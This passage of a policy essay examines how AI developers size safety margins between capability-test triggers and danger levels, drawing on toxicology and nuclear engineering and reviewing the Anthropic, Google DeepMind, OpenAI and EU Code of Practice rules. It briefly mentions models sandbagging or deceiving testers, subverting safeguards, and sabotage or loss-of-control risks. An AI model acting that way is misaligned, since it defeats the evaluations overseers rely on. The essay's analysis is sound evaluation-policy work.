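Bennekou and colleagues cite a comparison based on 289 public evaluations of pesticides. In rats, the highest harmless dose in the shorter study was typically 2.5 times that in the longer study, and the ratio was above 5.1 in a quarter of the comparisons. Part of the difference arose because rats eat less relative to their body weight as they grow, so a fixed concentration in the feed becomes a smaller dose over time. Other comparisons found typical ratios between 1 and 2, and the ratio approached 1 when the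 studies followed the guidelines closely. EFSA now recommends a factor of 2, provided that the shorter study measured the effects that matter in the long term, but does not apply it to chemicals that build up in the body.

Developers could do the same with old models, a method called backtesting. For each model, they would add the margin they now propose to its test score at release. They would then rerun the model with today's best scaffolding, tools and token budgets, and count how often the new score exceeded the old score plus the margin. None of these models has to be dangerous, because the developer is checking a prediction about scores. This partly answers the objection that AI has no history of failures.

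The number of models is the main limit. If ten old models all stay within the margin, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A developer would need 59 models without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Models from one company also share training methods and testers, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* rightly concludes that a default factor for chemicals should cover a chosen share of cases, and that assessors who are also unsure how the cases are distributed need a larger factor to cover the same share.

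Past errors can also be a poor guide to the next model. Extra tokens barely raised hacking scores until the models of late 2025, so a backtest on models from 2024 would have suggested almost no allowance for token budgets, just before developers needed a large one. Martin and colleagues describe the same weakness in toxicology, where the chemicals in the databases may not resemble the ones people are exposed to.

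Developers also replace a test suite once the best models pass nearly every task in it, and errors recorded in points on the old suite do not apply directly to the new one. Toxicologists avoid this problem because a milligram per kilogram means the same in every study. Recording past errors in doublings of effective compute would help, if developers could estimate how many points a doubling is worth on each suite.

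Despite these limits, a backtest is probably the most useful thing a developer could publish about its margin. A backtest on even a handful of old models would reveal a margin that is far too small.

### Stating a probability

Nuclear engineers start from the chance of error they are willing to accept. If a reactor loses its cooling water, certain limits must still hold, such as the limit on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. Engineers simulate the accident many times with different plausible inputs. Morreale and Novog (2010) describe the usual standard, the 95/95 criterion, which requires the result to meet the limit with 95% probability at 95% confidence.

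The 95% probability is the share of possible accidents in which the limit holds, and the 95% confidence is how sure the engineers are of that share, given that they ran only some of the possible simulations. The arithmetic is the same as in backtesting, so the criterion is met if 59 independent runs all stay below the limit. Running 59 simulations takes far less time than accumulating 59 old models.

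The example on the 60% suite addresses only half of this standard. Its one-in-twenty allowances correspond to the 95% probability, but the calculation doesn't show how confident the developer should be in them. The confidence requirement is meant to catch errors like the mistake in the exchange rate, which turned one in twenty into nearly one in two.

Stating a probability can also help avoid an unnecessarily large margin. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its staff in the 1980s accepted statistical analysis of uncertainty as a reason to relax "all but the required conservatisms" in the older accident models. A developer with good data on elicitation could similarly ask a regulator to accept a smaller margin.

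Engineers disagree about whether the probability of failure should replace safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that it should, because strength and load both vary, so a safety factor is a spread of values and a single number for it has no engineering significance. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, see the two methods as complementary. They consider probabilities useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. But they argue that in most applications uncertainty prevents engineers from calculating an objective probability of failure, and that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

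Doorn and Hansson's position fits AI better. A developer can assign a meaningful probability to sampling error, because it knows how many tasks there are and how they are related. Backtesting could make this possible for under-elicitation too. But a developer cannot assign a meaningful probability to a kind of scaffolding that nobody has thought of yet, or to a model holding back in tests. For these, it can only choose an allowance, say that it is a judgement, and reconsider it when something surprising happens.

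According to *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, engineers often treat calculated failure probabilities as nominal, because they depend on a model and on the available observations. These probabilities are still useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions. Similarly, evaluators can use the one-in-twenty figure to show that a 200-task suite allows a narrower margin than a 50-task suite, even though they shouldn't expect exactly one miss in every 20 dangerous models.

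A stated probability of one in twenty also needs to be justified. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's first policy by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collects other industries' limits for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum tolerable rates range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year.

Suppose a company tests one model a year that is on course to reach the danger level, and clears it one time in twenty. Meeting the loosest of those limits then requires that no more than one in 500 cleared models lead to such a disaster. The rate may well be that low, since a criminal would still have to obtain the model, use it competently and escape the police. For the strictest limit, the figure is one in 500 million, which nobody could demonstrate. The margin on a capability test can therefore provide only a small part of a case based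 on tolerable risk.

### Abilities that jump between tests

All of these justifications assume that ability grows smoothly enough for a trigger to detect it before it reaches the threshold. The scores listed in METR's template show that ability can jump between model generations with little warning. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4% and human experts 79%. OpenAI's next major model, o1-preview, scored 73.1%, closing almost three-quarters of the gap. On another biology test, where models look for mistakes in protocols, GPT-4o scored 20%, o1 33% and the average expert 38.4%.

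If a developer had set the danger level at the expert score on the first test and the trigger 20 points below it, GPT-4o would have scored just below the trigger, and the next model, o1-preview, would have come within 6 points of the danger level. Neither expert score is a real danger level, but the size of the steps between models is informative. Much of o1-preview's gain came from a new way of training models to reason.

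Some jumps occur because a dangerous task can require many steps that must all succeed. If an attack needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A test that records only completed attacks would therefore show a sudden leap after a modest gain on each step.

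The usual proposal is for developers to test more often and forecast between tests. Shah and colleagues suggest mapping each danger level to a test score, forecasting when a model will reach that score and preparing safeguards in time. Under METR's template, developers fit scaling laws, which are curves that show how performance rises with training compute or elicitation effort. The template also says that before training a leading model further, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that the next round will not carry the model past a danger level without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case.

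The reply is sound for jumps that come from long gaps between tests. It also works for many-step attacks if testers measure success on the separate steps, which rises gradually and so is easier to extrapolate. A reasonably good forecast also adds little to the margin. Suppose that one time in twenty a model exceeds the developer's forecast by a doubling's worth of ability. If this error is independent of the others, it raises the combined allowance in the example only from 1.6 to 1.9 doublings.

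A scaling law can't predict the effect of a new training method, because it is fitted to models trained in the old way. Shah and colleagues' assumption of continuity is of limited help here, since it concerns general ability and gradual increases in inputs. A narrow ability, such as finding mistakes in protocols, could improve much faster than general ability. A developer that changes how it trains its models therefore needs to test them again, even if effective compute has hardly grown, and should treat its old forecast as out of date until it has done so.

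### When caution piles up

Each of these doubts is a reason for a wider margin, but a developer that acts on each one separately can end up with a useless trigger. Suppose threat modellers are unsure about the 60% danger level, so they set it at 50% to be safe. The testers, who do not know this, subtract another 35.7 points to allow in full for every error and for growth between tests, which leaves a trigger of about 14%.

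A model that passes 20% of the tasks would almost always set off the trigger. On the example's median assumptions, if models actually become dangerous at a 60% pass rate, that model would need about 45 times more effective compute to become dangerous. Many other models that nobody has reason to fear would also set off the trigger. If it goes off for every new model, it no longer helps identify the worrying ones, and staff get used to explaining it away. A developer that wants that much caution would do better to apply the safeguards to every model and save the cost of the test.

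Toxicologists have argued for decades about how large safety margins should be. *Application of qualitative and quantitative uncertainty assessment tools* recalculates the US reference dose for dioxin, the daily intake that regulators consider safe. It treats the uncertainty factors that set the margin as ranges instead of fixed numbers. In all eight versions of the calculation, at least 99.5% of the plausible values for the reference dose were higher than the official one.

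Multiplying safety factors has the same effect as adding every allowance in full. Martin and colleagues tabulate an analysis by Gaylor and Kodell in which the differences between species and the differences among people each needed a factor of about 15 to cover 95% of cases. Multiplying the two gives about 230, but a combined factor of 46 covered 95% of cases because the two differences are rarely both extreme for the same chemical.

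Martin and colleagues nevertheless reject the view that the standard factor of 100 is too cautious. Estimates of the share of chemicals that need a larger factor range from under 5% to nearly 40%. Using the analysis they trust most, they calculate a share of 15% to 20% for safe doses derived from rats. The analyses behind these estimates also left out especially sensitive people. In their view, nobody can call a factor too cautious or too lax without stating how much protection it should give.

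For AI, this suggests estimating every input at its median, recording the uncertainty around it, and adding caution only once, through the chance of error that the developer accepts. The threat modellers in the example would then report 60% as their best estimate, with a range, and the range would go into the square-root formula with the other allowances. Outsiders could see how much of the margin came from evidence and how much from caution, and dispute either.

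Developers that lack evidence need a default margin, and Martin and colleagues' argument about chemical safety factors supports making it strict. If the default factor is a reasonable worst case, companies have an incentive to produce better data and earn a smaller one. A regulator could similarly set a wide default margin for any developer without a backtest and let the others use their own figures. A backtest might not support a smaller margin, though. Clausen and Cantwell point out that less uncertainty does not always justify a smaller factor, because better data may show that people are far more sensitive to a chemical than the rats it was tested on.

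## The margins in developers' safety policies

Company policies are much less precise than these calculations. Of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, only Anthropic has given its margin as a number, and it removed the number after 13 months. Policies more often state a retesting interval, which is how much a model may improve, or how much time may pass, before the developer must test it again.

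A testing interval limits how much a model can improve between tests, and a margin keeps the model below the danger level despite that improvement. A developer can have one without the other. Suppose a developer retests after every doubling of effective compute but acts only at 60% on the suite where the danger level is 60%. It has an interval but no margin, so a model that scores 59% could reach 64% before the next test. Another developer might set its trigger at 40% but test only once. This could be enough for a finished model, but if training continued, the model could reach 60% without anyone noticing.

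### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic also aimed to set its triggers so that a model would reach them with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the capabilities the company was concerned about.

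Anthropic added the buffer because a model might overshoot a danger level between tests. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue safely while the tests were running. It gave no other reason for making the buffer sixfold.

On the 60% suite, where each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points, a sixfold buffer equals about 13 points, which puts the trigger at about 47%. A fourfold increase before the next test uses up 10 of those points. The remaining 3 have to cover everything else, including the training that continues during the tests. Allowing for sampling error alone takes 5.7 points on a suite of 200 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 50% would reach the danger level by the next test, but it would score below the trigger about one time in five.

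The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its policy already counted cheap, known techniques as part of the model's ability and called for tests with close to the best elicitation available. The only enhancements the buffer had to cover were therefore those not yet discovered. After a fourfold increase in compute, a sixfold buffer leaves room for enhancements equivalent to a further 1.5-fold increase. Lifland and colleagues' central forecast implies a gain equivalent to about a 1.8-fold increase in three months, and their lowest about 1.4-fold.

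Anthropic expected that it might later need a wider margin. For higher levels of danger, it suggested testing after every doubling of effective compute, or using a larger buffer to allow for the pace of new post-training techniques.

The figure of six also limited how cautious a test could be, because Anthropic would replace any test whose real buffer turned out to be larger. Stating a number therefore protected the company from needless pauses as well as the public from late ones.

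The buffer also affected what Anthropic planned to do after a mistake. If it found that a model already on sale could pass the danger tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. If a model had passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

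### Why Anthropic gave up the number

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and reported four shortfalls, three of which concern the margin. Its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests for one area of risk had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

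Anthropic judged the risk from each shortfall to be minimal. It defended its rough predictions of the buffer by arguing that abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it might need quantitative predictions in the future. This argument is reasonable for the models of 2024, but relying on it means that quantitative predictions are least likely to be available once abilities start to improve in jumps, when they would be most useful.

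The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and the earlier rule of using 1% of training compute for elicitation. Anthropic would instead match the effort it expected from attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's results. In the policy's change log, it explained that precise methods can become outdated when researchers discover new techniques. It still hoped to set a precise buffer one day, but did not consider the science of evaluation mature enough.

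Anthropic also changed the interval. It kept the fourfold increase in effective compute but replaced three months with six, because the shorter deadline had made its teams run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. Under-elicitation can hide far more than three months of progress, as the tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a careful test every six months may give more protection than a hurried one every three. But a longer interval needs a wider margin. At Lifland and colleagues' central rate, the gain that the margin must allow for rises from about 1.8 to about 3.2. Anthropic lengthened the interval in the same revision that removed the number for the margin, so nobody outside the company could check whether the margin had grown to match.

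### Headroom without a size

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still included a margin but expressed it in words. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". According to a footnote, this standard includes "headroom" in case someone modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, or steals it and improves it in the months after the test. Anthropic added that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

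The standard covers later improvement, which the 2023 buffer barely covered, and it places the burden of proof on the company. But careful people could disagree widely about which advances would be surprising. When the six-month rule was written, one published central estimate put the yearly gain at tenfold, so a threefold gain between tests should not have surprised anyone.

Anthropic first ran a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. This meant that its effective compute had grown fourfold, or that six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If neither was true, the policy required no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, could ask for it. Anthropic aimed to finish any full tests within about a month of the quick check.

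Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no measure of how much post-training improves a model. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the main training run, on data from relevant fields such as coding and science, so a large gain from a new kind of post-training might not register as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Unless the officer stepped in, the six-month limit might be the only trigger for a new test. OpenAI's o1-preview shows how much a new training method can change in that time.

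Another footnote shows how a shorter interval can make up for a thin margin. If a model was just below a danger level, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. On the 60% suite, a model with a true success rate of 57% would reach 67% after a fourfold increase, but a limit of about 1.5-fold would keep it at or below the danger level. This protection depended on the officer choosing to set a limit and on a measurement precise enough to tell 57% from 60%.

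For automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier set of tasks as an early trigger. It believed a model could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher if it could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching that checkpoint would prompt Anthropic to start testing for the dangerous capability itself, but would not bring in the full safeguards. The company aimed to have its stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

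The first policy had been stricter about a similar ability, automatically requiring the next level of safeguards if a model reached the 50% mark on the self-replication tasks. Anthropic changed this to a checkpoint because it no longer thought that abilities at that level were dangerous enough to require those safeguards. The change may well have been right, as the first trigger was a placeholder. It also shows that a company can change a margin by revising its view of the danger, even if its testing stays the same.

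In March 2025, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level of danger before it trained models at the level below. It did so because dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels, and it committed instead to reviewing all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A developer cannot have a margin below a danger level that it has not defined, and the old promise had guaranteed that the next level would already be defined.

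### Version 3 and the move to argument

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the policy's whole structure on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company had committed under earlier versions to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it believes that one careful company stopping while others continue could leave the world less safe.

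Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (8 July 2026), has no numerical buffer and no interval measured in effective compute. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models on public release up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that cutoff could wait about seven months for its first report. Anthropic reduces this gap by publishing a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks.

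Anthropic's policy now uses "significantly more capable" in place of "fourfold", and Anthropic decides what the new phrase means. The three-to-six-month schedule applies to reports, not tests. Anthropic can test more often, and the policy calls for significant effort to investigate risks, but outsiders can no longer tell from the text when a test is due.

Caution now comes mostly from the wording of the thresholds and the standard of argument. One threshold applies when it is "plausible" that AI systems with wide access could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Because "plausible" is a low bar, AI systems should cross this threshold well before such sabotage is likely. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make severe harm significantly more likely, but it does not specify how far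 below a dangerous level of capability the model must be for that argument to count as strong.

The threshold for automated research shows the limits of this approach. It is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic would recognise the speed-up when it observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress. If normal progress amounts to a ninefold gain in effective compute a year, twice that rate means an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress would fit into one. The danger would already have begun by the time Anthropic observed this, so the only margin comes from acting when it expects the doubling, which depends on a forecast.

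In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it by the same amount. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggested that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible. These would restore something like the old checkpoint, but the July version does not include them.

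The missing margin matters less for the danger that a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already applies strong safeguards against this, which it calls ASL-3 protections. While those safeguards stay on for a model, nobody needs to know how far below that danger level it is. The distance to the next level, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, still matters.

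### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned early-warning evaluations, tests that a model should pass before it reaches a danger level. The company aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were supposed to leave an adequate safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds, but the company did not specify the buffer's size.

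A reader can still infer that Google DeepMind's buffer had to be larger than sixfold to cover a sixfold increase, even before any allowance for error. That is more than 13 points on the 60% suite. Anthropic's whole buffer at the time was sixfold, so Google DeepMind's should have been wider. Because Google DeepMind published no number, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the fixed interval with a general intention to test regularly. It also introduced alert thresholds, scores above which a model might reach the danger level before the next round of tests. If progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate, the company could test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

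This definition is better than Anthropic's fixed factor because it ties the trigger to the time until the next test. A developer that expects faster progress has to lower the trigger or test sooner. But an alert threshold depends on an accurate forecast, and outsiders would need to see the score, the forecast and the date of the next test to check it. The promise to adjust is also optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's review, found that Google DeepMind relied more than Meta on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

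OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 had the shortest testing interval of the three, calling for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. On the 60% suite, that limits growth between tests to about 5 points, half of what Anthropic allowed. But the draft did not say how large a margin should be. Without a margin, a developer that tests often learns sooner that a model has crossed a danger level but gets no advance warning.

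OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, but it sets no margin to allow for this. It leaves OpenAI's staff and leadership to judge how much more capable the model could be.

*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules while its assessment was still preliminary. Less than a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical level for cyberattacks. Acting early was the right decision, but it gained little time, and the framework had not specified how much time there should be.

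The new framework OpenAI is writing may be more definite. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is replacing the old one because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023.

The table sets out how the intervals and margins compare.

| Policy | Retesting interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|
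| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months | 6 times the effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4 times the effective compute, or 6 months | "Headroom", no size given |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None for tests; Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months | No size given |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning | "Safety buffer", no size given |
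| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests, no fixed interval | Alert thresholds, no size given |
| OpenAI, December 2023 draft | 2 times the effective compute | No size given |

### How an outside review scored the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares companies' frameworks with the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It covers the 12 companies that published a framework after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. One researcher scored most of the 65 criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the results. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

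Thresholds and risk limits come under "risk analysis and evaluation", the dimension most relevant to margins. It is the weakest across the industry:

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% |
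| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

Anthropic has the highest overall score because of its governance and safeguards, but Meta and OpenAI score higher on risk analysis. All 12 companies score below 25% for defining how much risk they are willing to accept. Without such a limit, a developer cannot justify the size of its margin. The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score only 39% for risk analysis.

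These scores are weak evidence about how safe a company is. The researchers chose an ambitious standard, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company with careful private practices but a vague framework scores badly. They also did not judge whether thresholds were well placed, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

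The ranking depends on what a reviewer counts. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI's researchers put the two almost level. They explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, whereas other reviews also count published safety research and reports on individual models. Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy. The researchers finished before version 3 appeared, so the score doesn't reflect the change to Risk Reports.

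### The case for judgement

Anthropic has made the fullest public case for leaving numbers out of safety policies. It argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be far stricter than the danger requires, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. In 2026 it dropped its lists of required controls for future models for a similar reason, saying the lists had proved too rigid.

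Anthropic could not reliably convert its sixfold buffer in effective compute into test scores, so the figure was less exact than it sounds. That false precision can do harm if staff stop worrying once a model is a factor of six below the trigger. A trigger written into a policy may also refer to a test that every new model passes within months.

These arguments count against a fixed number, but a developer can state a margin in other ways. For each model, it could publish the trigger, the model's score, the allowance for each error and its estimate of the danger level on the current test, then revise them all for the next model. The policy would require only that the company publish these figures. The board would not need to approve them in advance, so Anthropic's complaint that its tests change too often for board approval would not apply.

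Another reason for vagueness is legal risk. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. It would be easier to prove that a company had violated a margin of "six times the effective compute" than one described as "sufficiently far". SaferAI's researchers recognise that detailed commitments may create liability, but reply that the frameworks are meant to hold developers accountable. Both points are right, and they suggest that a law that punishes developers for breaking their commitments, without requiring those commitments to be specific, will tend to make them vaguer. The EU's Code of Practice instead requires a safety margin.

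### How an unstated margin can shrink

The main objection to leaving the number out is that nobody can tell whether a margin has shrunk without knowing its size. SaferAI's researchers make this point about risk limits in general, arguing that if a limit is explicit, outsiders can see any weakening of it.

Suppose that the danger level on a test suite is 60%, and a developer clears successive models at 40%, 46% and 52%, describing each as sufficiently far below that level. Each decision may look reasonable compared with the previous one. If the policy had stated a margin of 20 points, the second model would have forced the company to act or to announce a change of policy. Without a stated margin, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 while the text of the policy stays the same. The company itself may not notice, because its staff also judge each model against the one before.

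Anthropic's history supports the objection. Its 2024 review found that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that a round of tests was three days late. Anthropic could identify these shortfalls only because its policy then required the buffer and set a deadline. Under the present policy, the same tests would leave no shortfall to report.

The researchers give a similar example from xAI, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and the researchers note that the model's results on hacking tests exceed the draft thresholds. The public can make this comparison only because the draft gave numbers. The researchers do not show that xAI removed the thresholds because of these results, and the draft thresholds may have been too low.

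Anthropic logs changes to its safety policy and gives its reasons, whereas SaferAI's researchers found that some other companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic's Risk Reports set out the evidence on each model, and it has committed to an outside review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information that readers would need. Outside reviewers could ask how much margin is left and how much there was last time.

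A change log, however, records changes in the text of a policy, and a margin can shrink from one model to the next while the text stays the same. The past developments that Anthropic requires a Risk Report to review include changes in safeguards and decisions to use new models internally, but not changes in the distance to each danger level.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy included a first step toward a remedy. Before each decision to clear a model, staff had to forecast informally how it would perform on the same tests in the next full round, and how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve. A company that published such forecasts and then the results would in effect be checking its safety margins against later evidence in public. This would take little extra work, because staff would already be making the forecasts, and it would not tie the company to any fixed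 number. The July 2026 policy does not require such a forecast in a Risk Report.

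## The safety margin required by the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and to explain that margin to a regulator. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale harms specific to such models. Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is voluntary to sign, or by using other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Independent experts drafted the Code's Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and the European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

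The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it thought went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. But Meta still has to comply with the Act. For companies that sign, following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the preamble to the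 European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### How Measure 4.1 works

Measure 4.1 contains the rule on margins. The provider has to define tiers for each systemic risk, which are levels of risk described by what a model can do. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

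Risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, so signatories always have a next tier from which to measure a margin. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise from its own policy in March 2025.

The provider must then describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method keeps the risk acceptable. When it applies the method to a particular model, it must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards.

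The Code's example for the sources of risk is a model that improves after the assessment. These sources also include the tools a model can use, the number of its users, and the number and skill of the people who might misuse it. A provider may therefore need a wider margin if more criminals become interested in misusing the model, even if the model has not changed.

For the assessment, the Code gives under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as examples. A provider can establish that accuracy by backtesting its margin on older models, and has little evidence of accuracy without doing so. Sampling error belongs here too, although the Code does not mention it in this measure.

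Besides errors in measuring capability, the safety margin must allow for the chance that people get around safeguards or switch them off, or that the model subverts them.

Suppose a model has exceeded the 60% danger level on the test suite, but the provider considers the risk acceptable because its filters block 99% of harmful requests. Suppose also that the risk would remain acceptable as long as the filters blocked at least 95%, so five times as many harmful requests could get through before the provider reached its limit. If someone publishes a trick that cuts the blocking rate to 90%, that margin is gone. A lower trigger on the capability test would not have helped, because the model's test score has not changed.

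A filter that stops 99% of attacks still has a 63% chance of letting at least one through if an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. Appendix 3.3 of the Code therefore requires providers to test their safeguards under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more their decision depends on them. Providers must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

This kind of margin is useful for models that are already past a danger level, where a company's buffer below the threshold no longer applies. But it is hard to size, because the Code lets a provider express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", and nobody can say how far below "critical" a "moderate" risk is.

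### What the regulator gets to see

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

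A provider with a trigger at 39.5% on the 60% suite could report that it expects 12.5 points of hidden ability and later improvement, and that it allows another 8 points in case these or the sampling error are larger than expected. It could then state that its justification would fail if a new scaffold alone raised the model's score by more than 12.5 points. The AI Office could check the arithmetic and, later, whether such a scaffold had appeared.

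Other parts of the Model Report help the AI Office judge the margin. The provider must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must submit an interim version with the justification and the margins without delay.

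Measure 7.6 covers margins that go out of date. A provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer, so new tools alone can make an update necessary. If the provider changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

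For its most capable models, a provider also has to send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will replace the current one in less than a month. The first exemption is a weak point because a provider could claim it even after outsiders had built a much better scaffold, by arguing that the model itself had not changed. The better reading is that the capability people can elicit from the model has changed.

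Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A Model Report's summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the measure does not mention margins.

### The elicitation standard

Better testing leaves less error for the margin to cover. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more compute.

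Providers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the potential misusers in their identified scenarios. They must also match the tools and scaffolding that the model will have in ordinary use. A provider whose scenarios include a well-funded criminal group must test what that group could get the model to do, not just what the finished product does. Measure 4.1 still lists under-elicitation as a reason for a margin, so a provider cannot drop the allowance for it by pointing to its good testing.

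The Code leaves providers to decide how capable these misusers are, but it is more precise about who might steal a model's weights. Its security rules describe a "non-state external threat" as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The AI Office could ask providers to specify the team size, expertise, time and budget of the misusers they assume in their elicitation tests, so that outside evaluators could judge whether the testers had matched them.

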